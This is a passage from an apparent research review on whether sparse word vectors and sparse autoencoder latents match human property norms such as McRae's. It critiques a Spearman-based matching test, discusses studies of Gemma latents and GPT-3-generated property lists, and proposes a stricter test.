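| GloVe | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| word2vec | 32.4 | 35.0 |
| Images (average) | 29.2 | 19.3 |
| Images (maximum) | 30.2 | 18.3 |
| GloVe and images (average) | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| GloVe and images (maximum) | 36.8 | 39.1 |
| word2vec and images (average) | 27.1 | 37.1 |
| word2vec and images (maximum) | 27.1 | 38.9 |

The best sparse set scored 1.5 points higher than the best dense one. The much larger gains in the last two rows are due in large part to a weak dense baseline, because adding images to the dense word2vec vectors made them worse than word2vec alone. For images alone, making the vectors sparse lowered the score by a third or more.

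For the matching test, Derby and colleagues recalculated the sparse vectors on the concepts in the norms and adjusted the penalty until 97% of the values were zero, as in the part of the norms they used. For each property's column in the norms, they found the dense dimension and the sparse dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The sparse dimension was the better match for 63.2% of properties. Because more dimensions give more chances of a good match, Derby and colleagues also used singular value decomposition to reduce the dense vectors to the size of the sparse ones. The sparse dimension was then the better match for 81.1% of properties.

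This is the result most often needed by anyone who wants to connect sparse codes with property lists, and the direction is what they would hope for. But the measure favours sparse dimensions whatever they represent. Derby and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. Suppose that a property is true of a share *p* of the concepts, and that a dense dimension ranks every one of those concepts above all the others. No dimension could order them better, yet its correlation with the property is only

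√(3*p*(1 − *p*)),

or about .30 when *p* is 3%. The correlation is low because the dense dimension also ranks the other 97% of concepts, which are all tied at zero in the norms. A sparse dimension has the same ties. If it is non-zero for exactly the right concepts, it scores almost 1. If it is non-zero for equally many concepts and only a third of them are right, it still scores about .31 and beats the perfect dense dimension.

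A better measure would be how often a concept with the property has a higher value than one without it, counting a tie as half. It would give the perfect dense dimension the highest possible score. The dense vectors also had two smaller disadvantages. The test ignores negative correlations, so it misses properties that fit the negative end of a dimension. The axes also came from singular value decomposition, and people had already found such axes hard to interpret in the experiments of Murphy and colleagues. Rotated dense vectors, like those of Park and colleagues, would have been a stronger baseline.

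A win also doesn't show that the match is good. The sparse dimension wins whether the correlations are .80 and .30 or .12 and .10, and the paper reports only the wins, not the correlations. Derby and colleagues give some evidence that the information is more concentrated in the sparse vectors. In the classifiers from the prediction test, the weights were less even for the sparse vectors than for the dense ones, with a few much larger than the rest. But that test compared 200 dimensions with 7,144, so it doesn't isolate sparsity either.

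They also compared the vectors with brain recordings from nine people who had looked at pictures of 60 things. They calculated how similar every pair of things was in the vectors and in the recordings, then measured the agreement in two ways for each of two kinds of scan. They emphasise the highest scores, several of which went to sparse sets, and conclude that sparsity is reflected in the brain. But the dense set scored higher in 25 of the 32 pairings of a dense set with its sparse counterpart. This doesn't support sparse codes, but it isn't strong evidence for dense ones either, because many of the differences are tiny and the sets overlap in their sources.

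### Latents and property norms

The obvious next step is to repeat the matching test with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries are far larger. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that matches individual latents with the properties in McRae's norms or similar ones. Some papers with similar-sounding titles study something else. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to give its latents labels such as "Disaster Impact", rather than using properties that participants listed. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) relates latents to the brain.

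*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison with property lists, but it compares whole sets of latents with human categories. Bolik and colleagues gave a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, sentences such as "This is a robin" and recorded which latents were active on the word. They measured how similar two words were by the share of their active latents that the words had in common, as Rogers and colleagues had done with the properties in Garrard's lists.

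This measure recovered human categories to some extent, but at its best it did worse than the cosine between the model's dense vectors. Within most categories, the overlap between a member's latents and those of the category name had essentially no correlation with how typical people judged the member to be. The dense vectors also predicted typicality poorly. Garrard's lists had predicted it at least modestly, but that analysis compared each member with the average of its category rather than with the category name, and the word *bird* may activate latents that have little to do with the average bird. Comparing each member's latents with the average latents of its category would be closer to Garrard's analysis.

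A second experiment tested whether latents combine as listed properties might. If "yellow shovel" adds a property to "shovel", the latents active on *shovel* should stay active when "yellow" comes before it. In artificial data with known directions, wide autoencoders passed this kind of test. In the language model, adding adjectives switched off some of the latents for the noun, and Bolik and colleagues conclude that real latents don't behave like a simple bag of properties. Feature absorption might account for some of the loss. People's lists aren't perfectly additive either, since the properties Wu and Barsalou's participants gave for a phrase depended on what would be visible. But adding "yellow" seems unlikely to stop people from listing a shovel's handle.

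### Lists written by language models

A researcher can also ask a model for a list of properties instead of analyzing its vectors. Hansen and Hebart gave GPT-3 three questions of the form "What are the properties of a chair?", each with an answer from McRae's norms, and then asked about a new object. They repeated this 30 times per object with different examples. The pooled lists averaged 102 properties per object, or 67 after they removed properties that appeared in only a few runs.

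McRae's concepts average 13.4 properties, so GPT-3's lists were about five times as long at a similar cut-off. Hansen and Hebart suggest that people may produce a sparser set of properties than the model does. The comparison is loose, because 30 runs of one model aren't equivalent to 30 participants. More properties pass a cut-off when runs repeat one another, and two-thirds of GPT-3's passed. The human totals are also uncertain. Hansen and Hebart count 35.5 properties per concept in the norms of Devereux and colleagues, while Lucy and Gauthier count 16.1, probably because their version had a stricter cut-off.

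GPT-3's lists resembled the human lists more in content than in length. GPT-3 listed more functions than Devereux's participants did, but its mixture of property types was close to that in McRae's norms, which had supplied the examples. For 317 objects, similarities calculated from GPT-3's lists correlated with human similarity judgments at .62, compared with .63 for Devereux's norms and .56 for McRae's. GPT-3's lists and the human lists also accounted for largely the same part of those judgments. The lists differed within categories. For example, farm animals formed a tighter group in GPT-3's lists, while dangerous animals formed a tighter group in the human lists.

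The examples in the prompt may explain some of this agreement, as Hansen and Hebart acknowledge, since the model could have copied the style of McRae's participants. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a simpler request to GPT-3, "List the features of a" followed by the concept, with no examples. Five runs for each of 30 concepts produced 580 different properties, an average of at least 19 per concept, and more if concepts shared any. Suresh and colleagues warn that language models write "super-human" lists, with facts an ordinary person wouldn't know, and often invent properties. GPT-3 is now very old, so these figures don't show how long a current model's lists would be.

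More recent work compares probabilities instead of lists. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) takes two competing properties, such as "cool" and "warm", and compares the probabilities that a model gives to "The cucumber is cool" and "The cucumber is warm". The human score for "cool" is

(*A* + ε) / (*A* + *B* + ε),

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of McRae's participants who listed "cool" and "warm", and ε is a small constant. The models' scores predicted well which of the two properties people had listed. They were also much more graded, while nearly all the human scores were close to 0 or 1. The formula makes that almost inevitable. If one person lists "cool" and nobody lists "warm", the score is exactly 1, the same as if all 30 had listed it. People may well think of a cucumber as only slightly cool, but a table of listed properties can't show it.

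A model's property lists reveal little about how it stores concepts, even when they closely resemble people's. The model learned from text in which people describe things by mentioning what is worth mentioning. If it predicts such text well, it will write that owls have wings and leave out that they have no wheels, whatever its internal code looks like. GPT-3's training data may even have included McRae's norms, which had been public for years.

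If anything, these lists are evidence against inferring that a concept's internal code is sparse and positive because its description is. A language model's activation vectors are dense, meaning that nearly all their numbers are non-zero, and many of those numbers are negative. GPT-3 nonetheless wrote lists of a limited number of mostly positive properties. Its vectors could still be sums of a few directions from a much larger dictionary, as the superposition hypothesis holds, but the lists give no reason to prefer that account.

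### What would count as evidence

Of the three results, only a match between single dimensions and single properties would support the analogy, because only that result depends on which axes a code uses. Derby and colleagues attempted this comparison, but with a measure that favours their conclusion. For sparse autoencoders, a researcher could put each concept in many sentences, average each latent's activation over them, and look for the latent that best separates the concepts with a property from those without it.

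In a large dictionary, some latents will match a property by chance. Suppose that a property belongs to five of McRae's 541 concepts, and that each of 16,000 latents is active for five concepts at random. About 11 of those latents will share two concepts with the property, which gives each an F1 of 0.4. A researcher would therefore have to choose the latent using some of the concepts and test it on others. The test also needs yes/no judgments for every pair of concept and property. Otherwise, a latent for "has blood" would be marked wrong for responding to "sparrow", where the property is true but unlisted.

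The latents should then be compared with dense vectors rotated towards readable axes and with signed latents from a dictionary of the same capacity. If the latents under test matched people's properties better than both did, the resemblance would go beyond the zeros and positive numbers that the training method guarantees.
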